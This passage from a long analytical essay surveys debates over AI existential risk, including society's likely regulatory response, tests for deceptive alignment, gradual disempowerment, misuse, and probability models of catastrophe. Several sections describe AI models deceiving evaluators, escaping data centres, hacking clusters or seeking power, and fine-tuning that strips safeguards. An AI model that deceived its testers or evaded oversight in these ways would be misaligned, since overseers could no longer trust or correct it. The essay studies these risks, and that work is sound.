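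One of Schubert's examples was a story about the coming decades by Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher. In the story, a malicious user gets an AI model to create a virus that kills about a thousand people. Another model tries to found a cult that will free it from its data center, and a medical model hacks a computer cluster and starts recruiting strangers for an unexplained experiment. The public forgets all this as quickly as it forgets an oil spill. Schubert found that implausible. He reasoned that people understand oil spills and don't fear that one will lead to a wave of others, whereas these harms would come from a new and poorly understood technology that was growing more powerful every year.

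Barnett thought the assumption that society would not react was most apparent in an older picture of how AGI would arrive. In a 2011 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky described a small team in a basement that would combine a few deep insights with published research and build an AI able to reprogram itself. It would then overtake the world in weeks or hours. If AI went from obscurity to dominance that quickly, legislatures would have nothing to react to until it was too late. By 2023, Barnett considered this scenario very unlikely, at least as Yudkowsky had literally described it. The assumption had rested partly on a technical claim about speed, and it became harder to defend as large companies released one powerful model after another.

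Some readers still expected the final takeoff to be fast. One thought it would most likely take months, with weeks the next most likely. Another accepted there could be a lot of regulation beforehand but doubted that regulators could keep up once AI systems were improving themselves without human help.

Barnett gave three reasons for expecting society to pay attention:

- People think ahead and frequently, though not always, rely on well-informed experts.
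- AI capabilities will grow continuously and noticeably over years, which gives researchers time to study the risks of each model and demonstrate how it can fail.
- People naturally care about not being killed by AI.

The second reason matters most, since foresight and self-preservation help only when people can see signs of danger. Because that reason is a claim about AI, Barnett's optimism about society depends on a technical forecast, just as the older pessimism did.

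His evidence came mainly from 2023, when President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain held a summit on the subject and leading scientists signed a statement about extinction. All this happened while AI was still fairly harmless and had little economic effect. If governments did this much at that stage, he reasoned, they would do a good deal more once powerful systems were in wide use. He was describing a trajectory and did not call the policies of 2023 sufficient. (President Trump rescinded the order in 2025, though the Stimson Center, in *The Uncertain Future of AI Regulation in a Second Trump Term*, thought he would probably restore some of it.)

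The order surprised people who had followed the subject for years. One of them, Aaron Bergman, guessed that in 2018 he would have put the chance of something that good, relative to AI progress, at about 1 percent. Schubert replied that if people really thought so, their models had been seriously wrong. Sleepwalk bias would produce this sort of error, though a single surprise does not prove a bias.

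In the discussion of Barnett's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a user called JWS attributed the error to a libertarian distrust of government, a habit of avoiding politics, the expectation of a very fast takeoff, and treating AI risk as a purely technical problem. JWS also complained that prominent forecasting models did not account for a political reaction, citing Bio Anchors, which Open Philanthropy used to estimate when transformative AI might arrive. Barnett said that he broadly shared the libertarian leanings, but that expecting little regulation had never made sense to him, because someone who distrusts governments should expect them to regulate any frightening new technology, though perhaps badly.

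Another commenter, SammyDMartin, suggested that people who found the importance of AI obvious in 2021 had made a more general mistake. They concluded from governments' inaction that governments were incapable of acting, when officials may simply not have understood the evidence yet. SammyDMartin expected officials to act once they understood it, though not necessarily well. Harrison Durland, also commenting, asked how often a burst of political talk leads to real action. He agreed that pessimists should revise their views, but feared that governments would delay the rules, water them down or aim them at lesser risks.

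### Deceptive models and the forecast for 2035

An attentive government might still miss the hardest part of the problem. Barnett asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, which policies he still expected governments not to adopt. Habryka answered that he did not expect them to adopt any system of tests robust to "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well in tests or training so that it can pursue other goals later.

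Barnett considered two ways in which governments might fail to deal with deceptive models. They might never worry about deception, or they might worry and then relax when models passed superficial tests. He doubted both, for much the same reasons that he expected regulation in the first place. If deception turned out to be extremely hard to catch, he thought evidence of this would build up, for instance because researchers would deliberately build deceptive models and show how they escape detection. He thought regulators would then probably tighten the rules.

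He gave a 60 to 90 percent probability that the United States would adopt AI safety regulations before 2035 with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Assuming transformative AI arrives before 2035, he raised the range to roughly 75 to 94 percent. Mantic's forecast page *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?* gives 82 percent for a question about such rules.

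Barnett described several methods that the rules might require. Developers could test a model in a rigorous simulation, or alter its weights to get it "drunk" and then question it under varied conditions. They could use a second model as a lie detector, or search the model's internal workings for hidden motives. They could create many slightly different copies, hoping that one is honest and exposes the others. He did not claim that any method would be foolproof.

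SammyDMartin saw early support for this case in Britain, where the government's new AI Safety Institute planned to test for abilities such as deceiving human operators, even though nobody had yet found a real instance of deceptive alignment. He considered the idea that governments would not worry about deception already "empirically falsified".

The objection about superficial tests is harder to answer. One commenter argued that tools able to catch the most serious kinds of deception did not exist, and that without much progress in interpretability (the study of models' internal workings) even the easy cases would need onerous tests. A legislature can order companies to use the best tests available, but that does not improve the tests. Another reader bet that Barnett's forecast would come true but expected deception to remain mostly unsolved in 2035. These views are consistent because the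 forecast is about what the rules require, which is a good sign of whether governments are paying attention but poor evidence of whether the tests would catch a deceptive model.

Barnett's claim that regulators will adapt also assumes that they respond to evidence. *AI deceives to survive. Does anybody care?*, a May 2025 column in The Bend Bulletin, reported that lawmakers were losing interest even as evidence of danger grew. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, said that evidence of deception, hacking and self-preserving behavior in AI had mounted over the previous six months. According to the column, he saw California's decision to block an AI safety bill, SB 1047, as a sign of growing apathy. This is one columnist's account of a short part of a forecast that runs to 2035. Still, Barnett's argument requires governments to respond to evidence within a few years, and sooner if AI advances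 quickly.

### What society will not fix by default

Barnett concluded that people who work on AI risk should look for problems that society will neglect, because extra effort achieves little on problems that society will deal with anyway. His own candidate was long-term value drift, the possibility that the values of future AI systems will change over time. He did not think anyone was close to addressing it seriously. If such problems turned out to be easy or intractable, he suggested moving effort to other causes, such as improving institutions.

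He also worried more about bad regulation than about no regulation. Legislators who do not fully understand a technology can easily get the rules wrong, as he thought Congress had done with a 1998 copyright law that arguably discouraged research on cryptography. He therefore wanted policies to start modest and become stricter as evidence about the models accumulated. He opposed campaigns that merely raise awareness and proposals for an AI pause with no way to adjust to new evidence.

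Several readers drew almost the opposite lesson from 2023. They argued that the policies "did not just happen", because people worried about AI risk had done a huge amount of work to get them. They concluded that advocacy succeeds and that there should be more of it.

China offers a partial test, since concern about AI catastrophe had less influence there. One commenter pointed out that China still passed rules on deepfakes and recommendation algorithms in 2022, and rules on generative AI in 2023 that included requirements to probe models for bad outputs. The European Union drafted its AI Act before concern about existential risk was widespread. So governments seem to regulate AI without much prompting from people worried about extinction. But the Chinese standard did not focus on catastrophic risks, and the same commenter thought key parts of Biden's order reflected the influence of people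 who did worry about them. By default, governments may therefore pass plenty of regulation but aim little of it at catastrophe.

A critic noted that Barnett's forecast includes the effects of advocacy, whereas his advice depends on what would happen without it. Barnett answered that there was little value in predicting a world without intervention, because people concerned about AI risk would almost certainly intervene. That is a reasonable way to write a forecast, but if the rules arrive in 2033 after a decade of campaigning, their arrival will not show that the campaign was unnecessary. And if advocates stop because they expect the rules anyway, the forecast could become self-defeating in the way Schubert warned about.

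Barnett stated his view more strongly in April 2024, writing in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* that societies tend to overregulate technologies and that he found it hard to name one that was clearly underregulated. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, named synthetic biology, gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, and AI itself, even leaving alignment aside. Greenblatt put the chance that somebody would create an AI able to speed up AI research tenfold within the year at about 3 percent, and thought the danger of foreign theft alone justified very strict security rules.

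Barnett's idea of too much regulation also reflects his views about AI, as well as his political forecast. In the same post he wrote that alignment would probably be "somewhat easy", that unaligned AIs had moral value comparable to that of humans, and that faster AI progress could greatly improve the lives of people now alive. Someone who rejected those views could accept his prediction that governments will act and still want them to do much more.

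He conceded in the 2023 discussion that his disagreement with supporters of a pause often came down to the difficulty of alignment, not the social response. A critic agreed. The moves of 2023 had slightly raised the critic's hopes that governments might one day halt AI development entirely. But the critic wrote that few measures short of a halt would be much comfort as long as nobody understood AI systems as well as engineers usually understand their high-risk projects.

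## The case that technical and social risk cannot be separated

Some people who study AI risk argue that technical and social explanations cannot be separated, because an AI system's effects depend on who uses it and for what, and people's behavior depends on what AI can do for them. If they are right, nobody can estimate the technical danger first and add the societal response afterwards.

### How society affects the difficulty of alignment

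Dustin Moskovitz made a brief version of this argument when he counted the deployment problem as part of the societal response. He had in mind competition, regulation, public pressure on company leaders, spending on human and machine watchdogs, and the handling of information that would be dangerous to publish. These are all human activities that help determine whether AGI reaches someone careless.

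Rob Bensinger conceded in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* that alignment is partly a social problem too, because how reckless other groups are affects what a careful group's AI has to do.

Researchers can't say how hard alignment is without assuming something about the world the AI will enter. Suppose only three companies could build AGI, and all three would stop if they found a dangerous flaw. They could use their AIs only to design medicines, and engineers could switch off any that behaved oddly. Now suppose three hundred groups could build it, and a few would release it even if they found such a flaw. A careful group might then need an AI that could find and stop all the others, and would have trouble checking that AI's plans. An alignment method good enough for designing medicines might fail for this task.

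Solving the technical problem would still leave open whose intentions the AI serves. One commenter on Bensinger's post argued that an AGI able to take control of the future is dangerous even when it obeys, because the handful of people who give it their values would decide for everyone else. The commenter called this a "whoever wins, we lose" situation for a lot of people.

### Safety research in other people's hands

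Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at UC Berkeley who once worked at MIRI, argues in *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024) that no technical advance in AI safety is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who receives it and what they do with it. An obedient AI will help its user write code for an unsafe AGI. A truthful AI will give true answers to someone building a dangerous system. Tools for understanding a model's internal workings help developers build the next model faster, which may intensify a race.

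Companies adopt this research quickly because an AI that does what people want is a better product and a better tool for their own programmers. Critch therefore expects safety advances to almost always bring AGI closer, though he doesn't think that is always bad. If AGI came late, so much computing power might have accumulated that the first system could become very powerful very suddenly. He was also glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because the release helped the public see what was coming. He advises researchers to work out how particular companies and governments will use their results, but offers no shortcut for doing this.

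In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger, an AI researcher at Mila in Montreal, says that nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and developers then have a huge incentive to deploy it. Krueger calls this the "ditch of danger". He gives the example of a system that would earn its developer a billion dollars and has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Many people would accept that personal risk for much less money, but across eight billion people it amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, almost all among people who get none of the billion.

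Partial progress on alignment could increase the danger. The total risk from a system is the chance of wide deployment multiplied by the chance of catastrophe if it is deployed. In a hypothetical case, an erratic system has a 20 percent chance of causing catastrophe but only a 1 percent chance of wide deployment, for a total risk of 0.2 percent. If better alignment cut the chance of catastrophe to 2 percent but made companies 90 percent likely to deploy the system widely, the total risk would rise ninefold, to 1.8 percent. If further research cut the chance of catastrophe to 0.1 percent, the total risk would fall below its starting point even if deployment were certain. A regulator would prevent the temporary rise by refusing to allow deployment while the chance of catastrophe was 2 percent.

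If an AI that nobody controls is by far the largest danger, research that makes AI controllable probably still helps on balance, even though some people will misuse it. Companies would also have commercial reasons to work on making AI obedient, and would do so even if every safety researcher stopped. Critch's warning applies more strongly to methods that make current products more useful than to methods that matter only once a system is capable of taking over.

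### Harm that depends on context

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their criticism of AI hype, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that one usually can't say whether a model is safe without specifying how and where people will use it.

They give the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link. The email may be an ordinary message about a deadline. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model has no access to. A model could therefore reliably avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Disinformation raises the same problem, because a propagandist could ask a perfectly truthful model for accurate news summaries and add the misleading context afterwards.

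Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defenses against misuse have to be outside the model. Email scanners and lists of blocked sites stop phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. A company can also review the hundreds of requests that one account has made, which reveal much more about the user's purpose than a single request. Narayanan and Kapoor want outsiders to lead the search for dangerous uses because developers have a reason not to look hard. A developer that found its model was good for hacking, and could not prevent this, would have to admit to knowingly releasing it. So the technical evidence about a model depends partly on the incentives of whoever collects it.

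For decades, engineers have treated the safety of other hazardous technology as a property of the whole system, including its users and the institutions around it. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the work of Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, to AI. On this view, no choice about an algorithm alone can make an AI system safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote mainly about misuse and said their argument applied less strongly to accidents and other failures. They also allowed exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which a model should refuse to produce in any context. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor's focus on misuse limits what their essay can show about AGI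 ruin. A model that sought control for its own purposes would be dangerous almost anywhere it could act, so its internal properties would matter much more than they do for phishing.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to major technologies such as electricity or the internet. They reject technological determinism, the idea that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. They argue that new AI methods affect the economy only after companies turn them into products and other organizations change how they work. They expect this to take decades, with people remaining in control and spending a growing share of their working time controlling AI. They consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent, and warn that drastic measures against it would do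 harm if AI turns out to be normal.

Their emphasis had changed somewhat by November 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. They still expect the pace of human and organizational change to determine how quickly its effects arrive. They criticize many AI executives for assuming that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle, and note that some of the industry's strongest critics assume the same when they treat slowing AI progress as the main route to safety. They consider alignment only one of many defenses, and resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected.

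One of their examples is medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so the next task is to find out whether testing can be faster. Trials slow AI's effects because a company can't legally sell a drug until a regulator approves it. An AI acting against its developers' wishes wouldn't apply for approval, so slow adoption is better evidence about products that need permission than about systems that act without it. When reformers remove a bottleneck, society also loses some of the time it had to adjust.

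### Losing influence to obedient machines

Narayanan and Kapoor regard institutions as a source of stability, but a group led by Jan Kulveit of Charles University in Prague thinks AI could remove the reason institutions serve people at all. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humanity could permanently lose its influence without any AI plotting against it.

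People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott, but also because institutions need them as workers and consumers. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy. Companies mostly make what people want because people spend the money they earn by working. If AI did nearly all the work, most people would lose their main source of income, and companies would have less reason to serve them. A manager who disliked this could keep humans in charge of decisions, but would lose business to competitors that used AI to decide faster.

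Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that knows this has to be careful. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states" as a partial precedent. These states live largely on oil revenue or similar income, so they depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that taxed AI companies and relied on automated police would depend on its citizens even less.

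They make a similar argument about culture. The need for living followers has usually limited harmful ideologies, since a community that destroyed itself could no longer spread its beliefs. Ideas that AI systems create and pass on to one another would not have that limit.

The obvious remedies may move the problem somewhere else. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they come to depend on a state that needs them less and less. Rules that require human decision-makers cost money, which gives companies a reason to evade them, and a country that enforces them strictly may fall behind one that doesn't. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have little say over the future. In the worse one, machines outbid them for land and energy until they can't meet their basic needs. Each AI might follow its instructions throughout, so Kulveit and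 colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems isn't enough. They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Critch had put numbers on a similar fear in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). He gave a 35 percent chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AGIs and die out as a result. He added another 50 percent for extinction through "industrial dehumanization", a later process in which automated mining, manufacturing, construction and freight come to sustain an economy with no need for people. By these figures, if humanity survived the first AGIs, it would still have about a 77 percent chance (50 out of 65) of dying out later. Solving the control problem completely would therefore lower his total estimate of 85 percent only to about 77 percent, if nothing else changed.

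Critch thinks 1 to 10 percent of people would let this happen because they would accept machines as humanity's successors, out of selfishness, short-sightedness, hatred of humanity or devotion to AI. He expects this group to grow more powerful as the economy changes. He bases the estimate partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, from which he guesses that 1 to 10 percent of AI developers feel this way. That is thin evidence for such a high probability of extinction. His estimate also leaves at least 90 percent of people with a strong reason to object, and he has to assume that they will lose.

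Petr Jedlička, of the Institute of Philosophy at the Czech Academy of Sciences, doubts that people would resist so little. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he argues that gradual scenarios contain feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process. He recalls the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and the later riots against threshing machines. The workers threatened today are often skilled professionals who may be better at organizing, and American screenwriters have already used a strike to demand rules on AI. His criticism resembles Schubert's complaint about sleepwalk bias, but he directs it at a theory that puts society at the center.

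Jedlička grants that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues also considered the possibility of revolt, and answered that a state with advanced AI might detect and suppress unrest before it became a threat. Resistance would probably have to succeed fairly early, because strikers lose their leverage once machines have replaced them. The screenwriters had leverage because studios still needed them.

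Resistance also doesn't guarantee safety. Jedlička expects that AI could split societies into people who depend on the industry and people it has pushed aside, and he thinks the worst disruption may come from people's reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI. If he is right, a smooth decline is less likely and violent conflict is more likely.

### Dangerous discoveries

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks the debate pays too much attention to whether AI will escape human control. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he presents the fundamental danger as the power that superintelligence gives to whoever has it, human or machine. He worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could end humanity and are cheap and easy to make and use. Nobody knows of one yet. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the possibility that they exist the vulnerable world hypothesis.

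Nielsen doesn't think scientists can separate useful discoveries from dangerous ones in advance. Quantum mechanics led to modern electronics and much of molecular biology, and also helped lead to nuclear weapons. An AI that understood nature far better than people do would make more discoveries of both kinds.

An aligned AI might refuse to help someone who wanted to misuse that knowledge, but one refusal achieves little if another system will help. Armed forces and some open-source developers will want models with fewer restrictions. Removing restrictions can also be cheap. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model so that it gave far more help with pandemic agents. His example of a group that would want such help is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits whose leaders tried to bring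 about the apocalypse. Its attacks with sarin and other weapons killed dozens of people, far fewer than it intended. Nielsen fears that superintelligence would give such groups the competence they have lacked.

He also thinks alignment research makes matters worse in one respect, by making superintelligence easier to develop commercially. Customers pay for AI that behaves well, so the market provides that kind of safety, but hardly anyone profits from preventing the spread of a dangerous technology.

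Nielsen takes especially seriously the objection that people will handle these dangers as they have handled earlier ones, by controlling equipment, screening orders for genetic material and using AI for defense. He agrees that this approach has worked for thousands of inventions and expects it to keep working in the short term, but he doubts it will keep up once AI makes discoveries much faster than institutions can adapt. His own evidence is mixed. Scientists who had been working toward mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms that might evade natural immune defenses, published a warning and gave up the work before anyone had made any. Foresight succeeded in this case, but very few people had the skill to do the work, and superintelligence would remove that protection.

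Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Nielsen that restrictions inside a model can't prevent misuse, but they draw a more hopeful conclusion. They wrote in 2024 that information about pathogens was already on the internet, and that the hard parts of making a biological weapon were obtaining materials and doing the laboratory work. Nielsen considers that a reasonable answer for early AI but not for systems that can guide or carry out experiments. They disagree largely about how capable AI will become, but also about whether recipes for ruin exist, which Nielsen admits he can't prove.

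### Why attention to society can raise or lower the estimate

Considering how people would respond to AI made Matthew Barnett more optimistic and Critch much more pessimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor find the slowness of institutions reassuring, while Nielsen fears that slow institutions will fall behind. Taking society's response seriously therefore need not lower a person's p(doom).

Part of the explanation is that these writers have different human behavior in mind. Barnett is thinking of voters and officials who notice a danger and don't want to die. Kulveit and colleagues are thinking of competition in which anyone who holds back loses out. The same person can behave in both ways. For example, the head of an accounting firm might vote for strict limits on AI and still replace half the staff with it because a rival firm has cut its prices.

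How governments respond probably depends on the kind of danger. An AI that attacked a hospital would produce victims, headlines and a clear demand for action, and few companies would gain by defending it. A gradual loss of human bargaining power would include no single event that prompted such a demand, and each step would bring cheaper services. So Barnett could be right that governments will respond firmly to visible AI attacks, and Kulveit and colleagues could also be right that the same governments will let human influence decline. The long-term value drift that worried Barnett would be similarly hard to see.

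### If AI can overpower institutions

Bensinger and his colleagues can accept much of this and still regard it as secondary. A town with an honest council and a disciplined militia is safer from bandits than a badly run town, but the difference would hardly matter against a modern army. They expect a misaligned superintelligence to have that sort of advantage over every existing institution, so better courts and more responsive governments wouldn't stop it, and a slow decline in human influence wouldn't have time to finish. Critch's figures follow the same order, since industrial dehumanization happens only if humanity survives the first AGIs. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) makes the related complaint that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and that it misses how different superintelligent AI may be.

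The reply is strong if one AI, or several AIs working together, becomes far more capable than the rest of the world combined. It doesn't show that institutions are secondary before then, because they help decide whether anyone builds such a system. The reply is also much weaker if AI capabilities spread across many competing companies and governments, with none far ahead. Institutions would then have powerful AI of their own, and how well they used it could decide the outcome.

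The dispute therefore depends on how far and how fast AI will pull ahead of the organizations around it, which is a largely technical question. Kapoor and colleagues plan to test part of this by regularly giving AI agents open-ended research tasks. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers, although AI has been improving rapidly on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

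## How the weighting changes the probability of catastrophe

Anyone who puts a single number on AGI ruin has combined two kinds of estimate, even if they never wrote them down: how likely people are to respond to the danger in one way or another, and how likely ruin is after each response. The way to combine them is to multiply the probability of each response by the probability of ruin given that response, and then add up the products. In symbols:

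P(ruin) = Σ P(r) × P(ruin | r)

Here r is a possible response, P(r) is its probability, and P(ruin | r) is the probability of ruin if that response occurs. The Σ means "add the products for every r". The responses must not overlap and must cover every possibility, including that nobody does anything.

Claims about society mostly affect P(r), and claims about technology mostly affect P(ruin | r). If r is a ten-year slowdown, for example, P(r) depends on politics, while P(ruin | r) depends largely on how hard alignment is, but also on whether people keep to the agreement.

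### One forecast of society, two forecasts of ruin

Suppose a forecaster assigns a 50 percent probability to a weak societal response, 30 percent to a moderate one and 20 percent to a strong one. A weak response might consist of voluntary company policies, a moderate one of licenses for large training runs, and a strong one of an international limit that inspectors can check.

If the forecaster also thinks alignment is extremely hard, they might put the probability of ruin under these responses at 95, 90 and 80 percent. The total is 0.5 × 95 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.2 × 80, or 90.5 percent. A colleague who agrees about politics but thinks alignment is only moderately hard might use 60, 30 and 5 percent instead, which gives 40 percent.

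Now suppose that both become much more hopeful about governments, and change their probabilities for the three responses to 20, 30 and 50 percent.

| View of alignment | Ruin after a weak response | After a moderate one | After a strong one | Total at 50/30/20 | Total at 20/30/50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely hard | 95% | 90% | 80% | 90.5% | 86% |
| Moderately hard | 60% | 30% | 5% | 40% | 23.5% |

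The same good news about governments lowers one forecaster's estimate of the probability of catastrophe by 4.5 percentage points and the other's by 16.5. Arguing about Congress might not bring the forecasters closer together, because they disagree about something else.

Technical views do not always matter more than political forecasts. Someone might think that alignment is very hard to solve quickly but quite solvable with time, and so put the probability of ruin at 95 percent after a weak response, 50 percent after a moderate one and 5 percent after a strong one. Their total is then 63.5 percent with the first set of political odds and 36.5 percent with the second, so changing the forecast of what governments will do changes the total by 27 percentage points.

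### Testing Schubert's syllogism

Schubert expected many people to infer a fairly low probability of doom from uncertainty about the societal response, but the formula shows that this inference is incomplete.

Uncertainty about society is greatest in this example when each of the three responses is equally likely. In that case, the forecaster who thinks alignment is extremely hard gets a total probability of catastrophe of about 88 percent, and the one who thinks it is moderately hard gets about 32 percent. Both are equally uncertain about society, so that uncertainty can't be what makes the second number low.

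A weighted average always lies between its lowest and highest components. In the extremely hard case, nothing anyone could learn about politics would take the estimate below 80 percent or above 95. With only two possible responses, the formula can be rearranged to make the point plainer:

P(ruin) = P(ruin | weak) − P(strong) × [P(ruin | weak) − P(ruin | strong)]

The part in square brackets is the difference in risk between the two responses. Uncertainty about how society will respond lowers the estimate substantially only if a strong response is fairly likely and that difference is large. If a strong response has a 20 percent chance and the difference is 15 percentage points, the estimate falls by 3 points. If the difference is 55 points, it falls by 11.

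So the syllogism also needs the premise that some reasonably likely response would greatly reduce the danger. Schubert and Matthew Barnett may well believe this, and it may be true, but it is partly a claim about alignment, and Rob Bensinger's confidence depends on denying it. The syllogism does work against someone who accepts the premise and still puts the probability of ruin at 90 percent, because that person must be nearly certain that the response will be weak and should explain why.

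### A strong response can be a bad sign

P(ruin | r) is the probability of ruin in worlds where people respond in way r. It isn't always a good measure of the response's effect on the risk.

Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. Hard alignment causes more frightening incidents, so governments respond strongly in 80 percent of hard worlds but in only 20 percent of easy ones. A strong response reduces the risk of catastrophe in both, from 20 to 5 percent in easy worlds and from 95 to 70 percent in hard ones. But because most strong responses happen in hard worlds, catastrophe is more likely given a strong response (57 percent) than given a weak one (35 percent).

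The formula correctly gives an overall probability of ruin of 46 percent. But a legislator who used the same figures to choose a policy would wrongly conclude that strong action was dangerous. The figures show what tends to accompany a strong response, which is what a forecaster needs. The legislator needs to know how a strong response would change the probability of ruin if the difficulty of alignment stayed the same.

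Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne suggest in a footnote that the probability of doom given a particular safety strategy may be more relevant to choosing a strategy than an unconditional p(doom), which already includes assumptions about what people will choose. For example, someone deciding whether to support a treaty needs an estimate that doesn't assume the treaty will fail.

### Successes that come together

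Survival might also require several separate successes, as in Nate Soares's list of things that must go right. Suppose it requires a treaty, a working alignment method and a developer who can tell that method from a fake one. If each has a 30 percent chance and the three are independent, the chance of getting all of them is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 percent, which makes ruin more than 97 percent likely.

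The three successes probably aren't independent, because a society that achieves one is likely to be good at the others. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the world is competent. A competent world achieves each success with a probability of 80 percent, and an incompetent world with a probability of about 8.6 percent. Each success still has an overall chance of about 30 percent (0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 8.6), but the chance of all three rises to about 15 percent, almost all of it from the competent world (0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

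The correct figure is 15 percent because each success raises the chance of the next. The treaty initially has a 30 percent chance. If it is achieved, the world looks much more likely to be competent, and the chance of a working alignment method rises to about 66 percent. If that method is also found, the chance that developers recognize it is about 78 percent. Multiplying these three numbers gives 15 percent. Using 30 percent at every step ignores the evidence from the earlier successes.

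Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster divides an outcome into many stages, gives each a moderate probability without properly assuming that the earlier stages have happened, and multiplies these to get a probability that is far too low. Yudkowsky's standard example is an August 2015 forecast by Nate Silver, the American election analyst, who listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each, and so about a 2 percent chance overall. Trump won the nomination. One result can't show that 2 percent was wrong, but a candidate who has cleared four hurdles clearly has a better chance at the fifth than he seemed to have at the start.

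The fallacy makes the outcome at the end of the list look too unlikely, so p(doom) comes out too low when the steps lead to catastrophe and too high when they lead to survival.

Soares had warned other people about the fallacy and expected readers to accuse him of committing it in reverse. He granted that his conditions are correlated, and he also answered that listing more problems could never push his estimate of survival below the probability that he was wrong about humanity's future competence.

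That claim holds only if a competent world would almost certainly meet every condition. Suppose the competent world in the example faced fifteen conditions, roughly as many as Soares lists, instead of three. With an 80 percent chance of meeting each, it would meet all of them only 3.5 percent of the time, and overall survival would fall to about 1 percent, well below the 30 percent chance that the world is competent. At 98 percent each, it would meet all fifteen about 74 percent of the time, and overall survival would be about 22 percent. If the chance of a competent world were only 10 percent, survival would fall to about 7 percent, close to what Soares believes. His estimate of more than 90 percent for ruin can therefore be read as two judgments, that competence is unlikely and that little else would save us. The length of the list adds less to the estimate than it seems to.

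Besides the possibility that he was wrong about competence, he saw hope in the possibility that his whole model could be badly mistaken or that humanity might get through by luck. He also noted that scientists might learn to run copies of human brains on computers before anyone builds AGI, which would avoid the alignment problem at least for a while. A commenter called RAB thought he had left out other ways of surviving, including an early accident that prompts a huge effort, a slow takeoff, and AGI being further away than MIRI thinks. Leaving out any route to survival makes the estimated chance of catastrophe too high.

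### Many routes to ruin, one shared assumption

Soares called ruin disjunctive because there are many ways to reach it. Governments might blunder, teams might split, managers might choose a fake solution, or the technology might leak. If there were five such routes, each independent and 50 percent likely, the chance of avoiding all of them would be 0.5 to the fifth power, or about 3 percent.

But several of these routes lead to ruin only if alignment is hard. A leak of AGI technology matters far less if whoever receives it can easily make a safe system, and a manager who can't recognize a good solution does little harm when most of the proposed solutions are good. Because Soares's scenarios share this assumption, they are less disjunctive than they look. One can make this objection and still agree with him that alignment is hard.

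Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that alignment is hard, and that each of the five routes can cause ruin only if it is. If each route still has a 50 percent chance overall, its chance when alignment is hard must be about 83 percent. At least one of the five would almost certainly occur if alignment is hard, so the total chance of ruin is about 60 percent, compared with 97 percent if the routes were independent. Adding more routes of the same kind wouldn't raise the total above 60 percent. A critic would therefore lower the estimate more by disputing the assumption that alignment is hard than by disputing individual routes.

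Safety plans can have the opposite structure. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* counts eight conditions in Google's plan of April 2025 and argues that the plan fails if any one of them is false. If the conditions were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of being true, all eight would be true only 43 percent of the time. The essay recommends plans in which a condition can be satisfied in several ways. It finds one such condition in Google's plan, where either aligning an early AI or easily spotting its misalignment might be enough. The same caution about shared assumptions applies to these alternatives, since if an AI is hard to align because it understands people very well, its misalignment may be hard to spot for the same reason.

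### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report contains the best-known attempt to quantify the whole argument. He gives a probability for each of six premises, assuming the earlier ones are true. The last column shows how much each premise depends on people.

| Premise (up to 2070) | Probability | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Very capable AI that plans and acts becomes possible and affordable | 65% | Mostly technology |
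| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | Society |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power than flawed ones that are still attractive to deploy | 40% | Technology |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | Both |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | Both |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Values |

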